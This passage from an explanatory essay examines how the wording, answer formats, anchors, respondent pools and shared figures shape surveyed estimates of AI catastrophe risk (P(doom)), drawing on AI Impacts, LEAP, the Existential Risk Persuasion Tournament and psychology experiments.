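So far each step has had a single probability, but people are rarely sure of it. Froolow argued that accounting for this uncertainty lowers the estimated risk from 19% to 1.6%.

The method came from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it to study why nobody has found alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied those answers together, repeating the process 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher.

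Low answers dominate the product because high answers on other steps can't offset them. Four steps at 60% each multiply to 13%. A fifth step at 10% cuts that to 1.3%, and a sixth can't raise it, even at 100%. The effect disappeared when Froolow let the inputs vary by no more than 1%, so it depends on people disagreeing widely.

To get 1.6%, Froolow averaged the log odds of the simulated totals and converted the result back to a probability. Critics objected that this is the wrong average for deciding how likely something is. If a coin toss determines whether you live in a world with a 1% risk or one with a 49% risk, your chance of catastrophe is 25%. Averaging the log odds gives 9%. Froolow's own results show the problem, because if there is a 5% chance that the risk is at least 50%, that possibility alone contributes at least 2.5 percentage points, which is more than 1.6%. One critic put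 the ordinary average of the simulations at 9.65%.

Froolow replied that averaging log odds is a respectable way to combine different people's forecasts, which is true, and that the spread of results mattered more than any average. The spread would matter to a foundation that could fund research into whether the risk was high or low. The foundation might choose cheap precautions if the risk turned out to be 1% and drastic ones if it was 49%, and a plan designed for 25% might suit neither case.

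The simulation also distorts the spread, because it mixes answers from people who disagree. Suppose a pessimist gives 90% to both steps of a two-step argument and an optimist gives 10% to both. Multiplying each person's answers gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. If the simulation picks each step's answer at random, half of the combinations will pair a 90% with a 10%, and the average falls to 25%. Froolow acknowledged that the method fails when the answers to different steps are related, as they would be for anyone whose optimism about each step has the same source.

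Froolow also regretted asking for only one number per step. Some respondents wrote in to say that no single number could accurately describe their answer because it had two peaks, perhaps reflecting a step that would be either easy or nearly impossible.

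## How wording and nearby numbers move the answer

Even people who can settle on a single number may give a very different one if the question changes slightly. Researchers call the procedure for asking, including the wording and answer format, elicitation. Its effects are easy to see in surveys of AI experts, because the designers have often worded the same question differently for randomly chosen groups.

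### From 170 replies to a standing panel

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the first widely cited survey in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people in four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Of these, 170 replied. Müller and Bostrom asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents then had to assume that such a machine would exist and divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

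Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) kept much of this format in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* but surveyed a different group. In 2016 they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. They set a much higher bar for high-level machine intelligence, which now required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also changed the worst of the five outcomes to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

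AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and added questions specifically about extinction. According to the group's *FAQ* on its methods, 738 researchers replied, a response rate of about 17%. In 2023 it widened the survey to authors from six conferences and journals and offered them $50 each. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies, or 15% of the people reached. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024.

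Many of the old forecasts are out of date. In 2016, researchers expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT could do it by the end of 2022. The surveys are still useful as evidence of how people respond when asked for numbers.

Some people's views didn't fit the questions. When a few respondents in 2023 answered "never" or "infinity" to a question about how many years something would take, the researchers recorded 100 million years. They also changed "<20" to 20. Another 196 people gave probabilities that fell over time, which is inconsistent because anything that has happened by 2033 has also happened by 2043. The researchers removed those answers.

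Whether experts or superforecasters look more pessimistic about AI depends partly on how bad an event they are asked about. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026, in which respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. In the institute's earlier work on extinction, superforecasters had been much less worried than experts.

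Even when a question is carefully worded, its answer can be misreported. The panel predicted what share of its own members would say, in 2030, that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average prediction was 23%. The institute's report at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, and changed the wording in November 2025 after readers objected, as a commenter recounts under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The two are different quantities. If every panelist were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest something slower, the average prediction would be 23%, but nobody would expect "rapid" to be the most common choice.

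### A year or a probability

To find out when someone expects a new technology, you can name a probability and ask for the year ("In how many years will there be a 50% chance?"), or name a year and ask for the probability ("How likely is it within 20 years?"). Both answers are points on the same curve of probability over time, so the choice of question shouldn't matter.

In 2016, Grace and colleagues randomly asked each respondent for either years or probabilities, and the format affected the answers to every forecasting question. It affected answers again in 2023. Researchers who gave years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

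This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift that the 2023 survey became known for, when the combined forecast moved from 2060 to 2047. That shift was probably real, because AI Impacts used both forms of the question each time and weighted them equally. Surveys like this measure changes in researchers' views better than they measure the views themselves.

Nobody knows which form gives more accurate dates for advanced AI. An experiment on shorter-range questions slightly favours giving people a probability and asking for the matching value. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, recruited 1,147 people to forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. In one format, participants divided 100% among ranges of values. In the other, they gave the values that they thought the result had a 5%,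 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. People's accuracy in the first survey predicted their accuracy in the last one much better in the second format, with a correlation of 0.58 compared with 0.26. The second format therefore makes it easier to identify good forecasters, but this doesn't show that it produced better forecasts. Some participants misunderstood it and gave values in an impossible order, such as a 25% value above their 50% value.

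Comparing different surveys is harder still. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a survey that asked when AI milestones would be "achieved and made public". Grace and colleagues had asked when they would be "feasible", meaning that a well-funded laboratory could reach them within a year if it chose to. If a laboratory could reach a milestone but chose not to, or reached it and kept it secret, the milestone would count only in the survey by Grace and colleagues.

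The date in the question can also determine whether people seem to disagree. In spring 2026 the LEAP researchers asked about the length of software tasks, measured in human expert time, that AI can complete with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts, superforecasters and the public all expected between three and four hours by the end of 2026. But when asked what year AI would manage eight-hour tasks, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2037. Those answers could all be sincere and consistent, since the public may expect progress to slow.

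### Every task or every job

Some respondents in the AI Impacts surveys forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, while others forecast the same for every occupation. The table shows the date by which each group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
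| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The dates in the second column are 69 to 104 years later than those in the first. They should be no later, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation.

Grace and colleagues don't know why, and the wording may not be the only cause. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all occupations. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would replace workers, although they were instructed not to.

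This affects P(doom) too, because many step-by-step estimates start with the chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives by some date, which was 2070 in Carlsmith's estimate. If you took that chance from the 2023 survey, it would be above 50% using the question about tasks and below 50% using the question about occupations, before you considered alignment.

### Four questions about the worst outcome

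In the 2023 survey, nearly all respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, then answered one of three questions about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

| Question in 2023 | Replies | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, as one of five | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
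| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control AI, with no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is their total divided by how many there are. In the second row the mean is more than three times the median, because a probability can't go below zero but can go far above 5%. Ten people who answered 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% would produce almost the same figures, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.3%. If the person who answered 80% had said 99%, the mean would be 18.2% and the median would still be 5%.

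The median describes a typical respondent, while the mean depends heavily on a worried minority, so neither figure is "what AI researchers think". A newspaper could fairly report the same 1,321 answers as a 1-in-20 chance of disaster or as roughly a 1-in-6 chance.

The last row is odd. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so the fourth question should have a lower answer than the second, but its answer was higher in both 2022 and 2023. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the difference between the means in 2023 was about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It may be because, as support theory holds, naming a specific cause brings more reasons to mind. The medians exaggerate the effect because people like round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move a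 median directly from 5% to 10%.

Adding a limit of 100 years made little difference. Perhaps most respondents thought any catastrophe would come within a century, or perhaps they paid more attention to the word "extinction" than to the date.

The difference between the first two rows is also hard to justify. The mean answer was 9.0% for the first question and 16.2% for the second, but the first should be at least as high, because almost anyone would call human extinction extremely bad. Respondents answering the first question also had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which should raise their answers further. A few people might fairly answer the other way round, for instance if they fear weaker AI systems or don't think disempowerment would be so bad.

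The number of options may be part of the reason. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people tend to start by dividing probability evenly among the options they see, and then adjust too little. Even leading experts in decision analysis did this. An even split gives extinction 20% if it is one of five outcomes, and 50% if the only options are that it happens or it doesn't.

### Who answers

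Answers also depend on who replies. Müller and Bostrom's respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 18% on average, with group averages ranging from 6% among members of the Greek AI association to 24% among people at the AGI conferences. The most-cited authors gave 8%. In 2016, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with one from North America.

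A more extreme example comes from a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares of MIRI gave a short talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discussed it with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and then took audience questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event for their paper *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

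Before the talk, the audience's median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% band. The median among AI researchers had been 5% in 2023. People who attend a talk arguing that AI will kill everyone are presumably more worried than average, but Kestin and Soares also changed the question. They told people to assume that AI companies would go "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which rules out strict regulation preventing the catastrophe. They also replaced the blank answer box with seven bands, only one of which was below 5%.

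Bands can change answers by suggesting what is normal. In 1985 the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues asked people in Germany how much television they watched each day. When the highest option was "more than two and a half hours", 16% chose it. When the lowest option was "up to two and a half hours", 38% chose a higher one. The middle option at Harvard was 40–60%, labelled "roughly a coin flip".

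A different question from the same event is better evidence about the audience. Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the exact words of a statement that the heads of the leading AI companies signed in 2023. Even before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed. When surveys used the same wording, 70% of US voters agreed in 2023, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. AI improved a lot between these surveys, which may explain some of the gap, but the undergraduates answered later than the voters and agreed much less.

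After the talk, 29 people gave a higher band for the risk, 6 gave a lower one and 54 didn't change. The average estimate rose by about 6 percentage points. The median rose by a whole band, from a midpoint of 50% to 70%, which made the effect look about three times as large. People who knew little about the subject moved most. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two moved down and none moved up.

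An influx of worried respondents, which critics of the AI Impacts surveys have suspected, can't explain the 5% median. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. More importantly, respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI had the same median as everyone else. But this also means that many answers came from people who had barely considered the subject, and such people are likely to depend most on cues in the question.

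### Anchoring

A number that someone has just seen can also pull their next estimate toward it, even when the number is irrelevant. This effect is called anchoring. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known demonstration in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, in front of each participant. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for people who saw 10 and 45% for people who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

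One way to measure the effect is to divide the gap between the estimates by the gap between the anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36

An index of 0 would mean that people ignored the anchor, and an index of 1 would mean that their estimates moved by the same amount as the anchor.

Anchoring has survived replication much better than many famous findings in psychology. In 2014, the Many Labs project retested 13 psychological effects with more than 6,000 participants at 36 sites. It included four anchoring questions, all of which showed large effects. In one, participants estimated the height of Mount Everest after comparing it with either 2,000 or 45,500 feet. Anchoring is less dependable when people see a number without being asked to compare it with the quantity they are estimating.

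Nearby numbers influence experts too. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents inspect a real house and read a ten-page information pack that was identical except for the asking price. The agents' valuations moved by 41% of the difference between the lowest and highest asking prices. Business students' valuations moved by 48%, but the agents were much less likely to admit that the asking price had influenced them. An asking price contains some information about a house, but experts can also be influenced by numbers that are irrelevant. In 2006 Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack found that German legal professionals who had rolled a total of 3 with loaded dice recommended about five months in prison for a shoplifter, while those who had rolled a 9 recommended about eight.

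These experts were judging familiar matters and had far more relevant experience than anybody has with AI catastrophes, so P(doom) is probably at least as easy to anchor as the price of a house. An interviewer who asks "Is it above 10%?" is asking for the same kind of comparison that Tversky and Kahneman used, and public lists of famous people's estimates provide many anchors. Rohin Shah wrote down his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's, a sensible precaution that had no downside for him.

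### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The Forecasting Research Institute found the largest known effect of how a question is asked on estimates of AI risk. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated risks to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. For comparison, it also surveyed 912 college graduates recruited online. Their median estimates were a 2% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause.

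The researchers then asked the same group again, this time showing them ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million). Participants had to complete the phrase "1 in X" for each risk. The median estimate was now 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

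A 1-in-30-million chance of extinction is 600,000 times lower than a 2% chance. With eight billion people alive, the 2% chance amounts to 160 million deaths on average, and the smaller chance to about 270. A government would treat these as completely different problems.

The researchers changed at least two things at once, one of which was the answer format. Very small percentages are awkward to type, since 1 in 30 million is about 0.0000033%, whereas in the "1 in X" format you can make a risk ten times smaller by adding a zero. People also tend to see percentages in weather forecasts and election polls, where most numbers are fairly large, and "1 in a million" in writing about lotteries.

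The other change was the examples, which might have worked as anchors or as useful information. Repeating the question was arguably a third change, because it can suggest that the first answer was wrong.

To separate the effect of the format from that of the examples, the institute would need two more groups, one that read the examples and answered in percentages, and one that completed "1 in X" without any examples. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested another useful test that keeps the "1 in X" format but uses common events as examples, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If the estimates stayed tiny, the format would be the main cause.

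A later test suggests that the examples influenced people's answers. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described it in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When the researchers removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number left. Karger suggested that these people might be badly calibrated, or might only mean that the risk was very low.

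The second possibility would also explain the original 2%. On a scale from 0% to 100%, a low whole number is a natural way to say "very unlikely", so many participants may have held the same vague opinion throughout and chosen a number near the bottom of whichever scale they were given. Survey instructions often do little to prevent this. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, explains in its instructions what 0%, 50% and 100% mean, but describes everything below 50% as more likely not to occur, which is equally true of 40% and one in a billion.

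Karger's favourite example of the problem is Lina Khan. As he tells it, she called herself an optimist about AI causing human extinction, and when an interviewer asked if that meant the chance was zero, she said it wasn't zero but "maybe like 15%". Khan may have had good reasons for 15%, but few people would call that an optimistic chance of extinction. Listeners would probably have imagined a much lower number if she had only called herself an optimist, and she might have given a lower number herself if the interviewer had first mentioned the chance of being struck by lightning.

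The 1-in-30-million figure isn't necessarily better than the 2%, because nobody has shown that either form of the question gives more accurate estimates of extinction risk. It would be a mistake to quote the 2% as a considered judgement or to conclude from the lower figure that the public really thinks AI is harmless.

### Are the experts anchored too?

A sceptical reader of the tournament report argued that anchoring might explain the experts' numbers as well. Before forecasting, participants could read a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, 0–10%, 0.05% and 5%. The AI experts' final median was 3%, which the reader thought might not be a coincidence. One participant, who gave 22%, suspected that others had treated the 10% on the list as the extreme "doomer" opinion and hadn't wanted to go above it.

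The other evidence from the tournament fits this theory less well. Superforecasters had the same list and finished at 0.38%. The experts' median fell from 6% in the first round, when they answered privately, to 3% by the end, which is further from 5%. Most of their individual answers were spread fairly evenly between about 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, rather than bunched around 5%. Anchoring could still have shifted the whole spread up or down, and experts might be easier to anchor than superforecasters. Finding out would have required hiding the list from a random half of them.

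Someone who uses the list deliberately isn't anchored in the ordinary sense. One expert defended a forecast by citing a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Deferring to an authority in this way may be reasonable, but if several experts all defer to Ord, their forecasts aren't independent evidence.

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought that the change in format that produced 1 in 30 million would affect experts less than the public, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. The sceptic agreed that the effect would be smaller, but pointed out that an effect of six orders of magnitude could shrink a great deal and still be large. If "1 in X" lowered experts' answers by a factor of only 1,000, their 3% would become 0.003%. As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the "1 in X" question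 on experts or superforecasters.

AI Impacts gives three reasons to doubt that its respondents meant something far below 5%. Someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% and felt obliged to type a whole number would more likely type 0 or 1 than 5. Many others gave 10% or more, and they can't all have meant something tiny. People who had thought a lot about the subject would surely have come across other rare risks, yet they gave figures similar to or slightly higher than everyone else's.

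People who are already worried have more reason to keep thinking about AI, which weakens the last argument. The first argument has a more serious problem, because the graduates in the tournament survey did what AI Impacts finds hard to imagine. As a group, they gave medians of 2% and 5%, and then 1 in 30 million and 1 in 15 million. AI researchers have much more mathematical training, which probably helps, but Grace and colleagues still list the "1 in X" result among the reasons to doubt that their respondents' forecasts are accurate.

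The employee's reply is most convincing for researchers who have already worked out a probability. A researcher who has settled on 3% can convert it to "1 in 33" and should give the same answer in either format, but one who first thinks about a number when a form asks for it has little to go on except the form. Much the same is true of the wording effects in the AI surveys, so they are a stronger objection to collecting figures from everybody than to a researcher publishing one voluntarily. However, even a considered figure may have started as a reaction to somebody else's.

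### Testing ways to ask about rare events

After the tournament, the institute asked for ideas in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, which listed better methods for low probabilities among five topics it wanted to study. Karger said in 2024 that the researcher Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others, but Karger didn't know whether this would hold up with more data.

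Experiments like this can measure accuracy because they use rare events with known frequencies. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that somebody in the US would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. Karger then told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably killed more people than lightning, and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The right answer was around 1 in 50,000.

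The lightning figure moved her estimate a long way, as an anchor would, but in the right direction, because she knew something about how the two risks compared. It is much harder to say whether AI is more or less likely to cause human extinction than lightning is to kill a particular person. Karger hopes to work up to such comparisons gradually, with questions such as how likely lightning will be to kill someone in 50 years, where past frequencies still help but are less reliable.

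## Whether trading numbers crowds out argument

Some critics think that once somebody has given a number, people discuss the number and neglect the reasons for it. They would object even if everyone answered the same carefully worded question, in the same format, with no other number to sway them.

Trading numbers could crowd out argument in several ways. People might sort each other into camps by their P(doom), copy each other's figures, or put less effort into working out what would cause a catastrophe. Each of these needs its own evidence, because one can happen without the others. Friends could copy each other's figures without any hostility, for example, and people who strongly dislike each other's figures could still argue at length about causes.

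No known study has tested any of this on alignment researchers, for instance by having a random half of them state a P(doom) before a discussion. Claims about the field are mostly anecdotal, and most of the relevant experiments used ordinary volunteers and questions with known answers. The main exception is a long tournament about risks to humanity, in which people had to give both numbers and reasons.

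### P(doom) as a badge

Yudkowsky compared P(doom) to an astrological sign, and Isaac King called it a shibboleth, but neither counted how often people use it that way. King labels his *Stop talking about p(doom)* "complete speculation", informed by arguments on Twitter. He recalls a tweet saying that too low a P(doom) could now get you barred from the "EA [effective altruism] cuddle pile", but he couldn't find it again.

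King also worries that the term makes "doomers" look to outsiders like a single group, which opponents can dismiss as soon as one member makes a bad argument. A commenter replied that believing AI might kill everyone marks people as a group far more than the term does, and is much easier to ridicule. King disagreed, because he thinks people react more to phrases than to ideas. He pointed out that some people reject the label "effective altruist" but still try to give to effective charities. If he is right, dropping the term would make some listeners more receptive, but the commenter is surely right that the camps would still exist.

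A LessWrong commenter complained that people ignore anyone whose P(doom) is too high or too low, and called this "evaporative cooling". The term describes a group whose moderate members leave, which makes the remaining members more extreme on average. For example, if five people give figures of 5%, 10%, 30%, 60% and 80%, their average is 37%. If the others stop listening to the two lowest and those two leave, the average rises to 57%, even though nobody has learned anything about AI.

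One experiment suggests that people can divide over even a trivial number. In 1971 the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues had schoolboys in Bristol estimate how many dots had flashed on a screen, then told them, at random, that they tended to guess too high or too low. When the boys later divided money between other boys, they tended to favour those with the same label, although they gained nothing themselves. People care much more about human extinction than about dots, so it would be surprising if P(doom) never had this effect. But the boys knew nothing about the recipients except their labels, whereas alignment researchers already know a lot about each other's views and employers.

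Exchanging numbers can bring opposing camps closer together. Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola reported in 2019 that when Americans saw estimates of politically charged facts from members of their own party and could revise their answers, both parties' estimates became more accurate and closer to each other. The participants were anonymous and were paid for accuracy, neither of which is true of someone who gives a P(doom) at a social gathering.

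### Copying and double counting

An own-model estimate is the probability a person's own reasoning gives, before any adjustment for what others believe. Suppose one researcher's reasoning gives a 40% chance of catastrophe, and two others' reasoning gives 10%. The first is well known, so the other two move halfway towards that figure and start saying 25%. A survey of all three would find an average of

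(40% + 25% + 25%) / 3 = 30%

but the average of their own-model estimates is

(40% + 10% + 10%) / 3 = 20%

The 30% answer gives the first researcher's reasoning the weight of two people out of three. It also makes the researchers seem to agree more than they do, because the answers now range from 25% to 40% instead of from 10% to 40%. If a newcomer reads the survey and moves halfway towards 30%, the next survey will count the first researcher's reasoning again.

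The other two may still have been right to adjust their estimates. They might have good evidence that the first researcher understands AI better than they do, and people making a decision should use everything they know, including what others think. The problem is averaging the adjusted estimates as though they were independent. King includes the difference between a person's "inside view" probability and their final one among the things that P(doom) leaves unclear. A survey could ask for both, although someone who has spent years reading the same forum as everyone else may not be able to separate them.

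Agreement is much stronger evidence when people reach it independently. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) retells an example from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which President Obama asks ten advisers whether a raid on Osama bin Laden will succeed, and each says 70%. He should be more confident than any of them if they have separate sources, such as satellite pictures and decoded messages, but not if they all rely on the same one. With just two advisers, wholly separate evidence and even odds to begin with, the combined odds would be

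(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.7 / 0.3) = 5.4

which is a probability of 84%. Tetlock found that pushing groups' combined forecasts towards 0% or 100% in this way made them more accurate in the forecasting tournaments of the early 2010s. Doing the same to a set of copied P(doom) figures would be a mistake, because it would treat one person's evidence as several people's.

Jan Lorenz and colleagues published the best-known experiment on copying estimates in 2011. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them factual questions about Switzerland, such as how long its border with Italy is. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between answers, some saw the group's average, some saw everyone's individual answers and some saw nothing. Among students who saw the average or the individual answers, estimates moved closer together and confidence rose,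 but the groups did not become substantially more accurate.

Simon Farrell replied the same year that individual students had benefited, because their own answers moved closer to the truth on average. Both findings can be true. In the example of the three researchers, suppose that someone who knew everything they know would say 20%. Before any copying, they are wrong by 20, 10 and 10 points, an average of about 13, but their errors cancel out and the group average is exactly right. After two of them copy, they are wrong by 20, 5 and 5 points, an average of 10, but the errors no longer cancel out, so anyone relying on the survey's average would be wrong by 10 points.

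Later work suggests the effect depends on who sees whose numbers. In 2017 Becker, Brackbill and Centola had more than a thousand people estimate quantities online and revise their answers after seeing a few other people's. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the group average became more accurate, because people who had started further from the truth tended to change their answers more. When everyone could see one central person, the group average moved towards that person's answer, whether or not it was accurate.

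Arguments about P(doom) probably resemble the second arrangement more, since the same few famous people appear on every public list. The first arrangement also worked because people with good answers had some sense that they should stick to them. It is hard to see how anyone could reliably judge when to stick to an estimate of the risk of human extinction.

There is some anecdotal evidence that people who study AI risk copy estimates. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute said that many people cite the table of risks in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, although the estimates come from one philosopher who isn't a specialist in every risk he covers. Ord gives a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within about a century. Nobody has measured how much his figure has influenced other people's estimates.

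### Less effort on reasons

The LessWrong commenter who compared a credence to an average deliberately leaves numbers out of posts, thinking that about half of the discussion would otherwise be about the number instead of the post's point. Counting comments would be an easy way to check this, but nobody seems to have done it. There are also clear counterexamples. Joe Carlsmith's reviewers wrote long explanations beside their probabilities, and Max Harms and Bentham's Bulldog used theirs to find what they disagreed about.

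A series of studies on hiring decisions, reported by Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt in 2010, gives the charge better support. Each member of a group had only some of the facts about several options. Each person's own facts favoured the wrong option, and the group could identify the best one only by pooling what everyone knew. People who learned the others' preferences at the start paid less attention to the facts that came up afterwards and were less likely to choose correctly.

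Alignment researchers face a similar problem when each knows something different about an AI system. If they open by announcing their P(doom)s, they may listen less carefully to what follows. But the participants in those studies announced a preferred option, which commits a person to a side more than saying "30%" does. An opening statement without a number, such as "I think alignment is basically hopeless", might do just as much harm.

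Studies of the Delphi method compare sharing numbers with sharing reasons more directly. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the method in the 1950s to collect expert judgements without letting senior or forceful people dominate. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, a facilitator sends back a summary of the answers, and the experts can then revise theirs, often several times. The summary may contain only numbers, such as the median and range, or it may also include the experts' reasons.

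Gene Rowe and George Wright compared these versions in 1996. People who received reasons changed their forecasts less than people who received only numbers, but the changes they made tended to improve accuracy. Roger Best had found in 1974 that adding reasons to the median and range made a panel more accurate on one of two questions. These are small studies of fairly ordinary forecasts, so they are weak evidence about AI, but they suggest that people who see only numbers can change their estimates for poor reasons. They also suggest that you can't judge a discussion by how much people's estimates converge.

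Researchers now use the Delphi method for AI risk as well. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used it with 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years on current trends. The study did not test whether sharing reasons gives better answers than sharing numbers.

In *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* (2018), Julia Minson, Jennifer Mueller and Richard Larrick studied pairs of people who estimated quantities together. Pairs who talked before either person had made an estimate did much worse than pairs who first made estimates separately, because they considered too narrow a range of answers. Critics of P(doom) might expect the opposite, since Yudkowsky recommends discussing a question first and choosing a number at the end. When both people had already made an estimate, discussion helped them catch enormous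 mistakes on questions whose answer could be almost any size, but it was only about as accurate as averaging the two estimates when the answer had natural limits.

Discussing P(doom) might improve accuracy, although the study could seem to imply that it adds little because a probability has natural limits. Two people who say 3% and 0.0001% differ by a factor of 30,000, and discussion might catch a mistake that large. The study also measures accuracy on questions with known answers, and a pair could reach a good estimate without either person understanding why it was right.

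Joaquin Navajas and colleagues found in 2018 that discussion can make answers much more accurate after people have committed to their own. They asked more than 5,000 people at an event in Buenos Aires factual questions, then had groups of five discuss some of the questions and agree on answers. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of everyone's first answers.

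These experiments support writing down a number privately before a conversation, which also prevents copying, but not asking everyone to say their numbers aloud at the start. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's results are a reason to avoid that. A researcher could instead work out a P(doom) alone and reveal it after both sides have explained their reasons.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

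The largest test of whether people can exchange both numbers and reasons about AI catastrophe ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (A summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute swaps these figures.) About 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and the rest in nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk generally.

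Karger recalls spending about six months on the tournament's definitions, including roughly three pages on what counts as a catastrophe caused by AI. Human extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. The tournament had 59 questions, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), and participants typically spent dozens of hours on it. Everyone forecast the main risks to humanity, plus a random selection of questions about the nearer future, such as how much the largest AI experiment would cost.

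The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made their forecasts privately.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters and experts joined teams of experts, and they discussed and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, which did the same.
4. Each team read other teams' forecasts, and its members could revise their own once more.

Participants also had to explain their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. The institute also set aside money to reward accuracy in 2024 and 2030 on questions whose answers would be known soon.

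Paying for accuracy about 2100 is harder, because few people will change their forecast today to earn $10 in 2100. The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probabilities, then earned rewards for accurately predicting the superforecasters' and experts' answers. In an earlier experiment with 1,500 members of the public, Karger and his colleagues had found that people paid to predict superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid to predict the events themselves, and that both groups were more accurate than people who weren't paid for accuracy. Those questions had answers in the near future, so nobody knows whether the method works for 2100. The method did, however, keep participants' own beliefs separate from their guesses about other people's.

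| Median probability by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes human extinction (first stage) | 6% | 0.5% |
| AI causes human extinction (final) | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years (final) | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction from any cause (final) | 6% | 1% |
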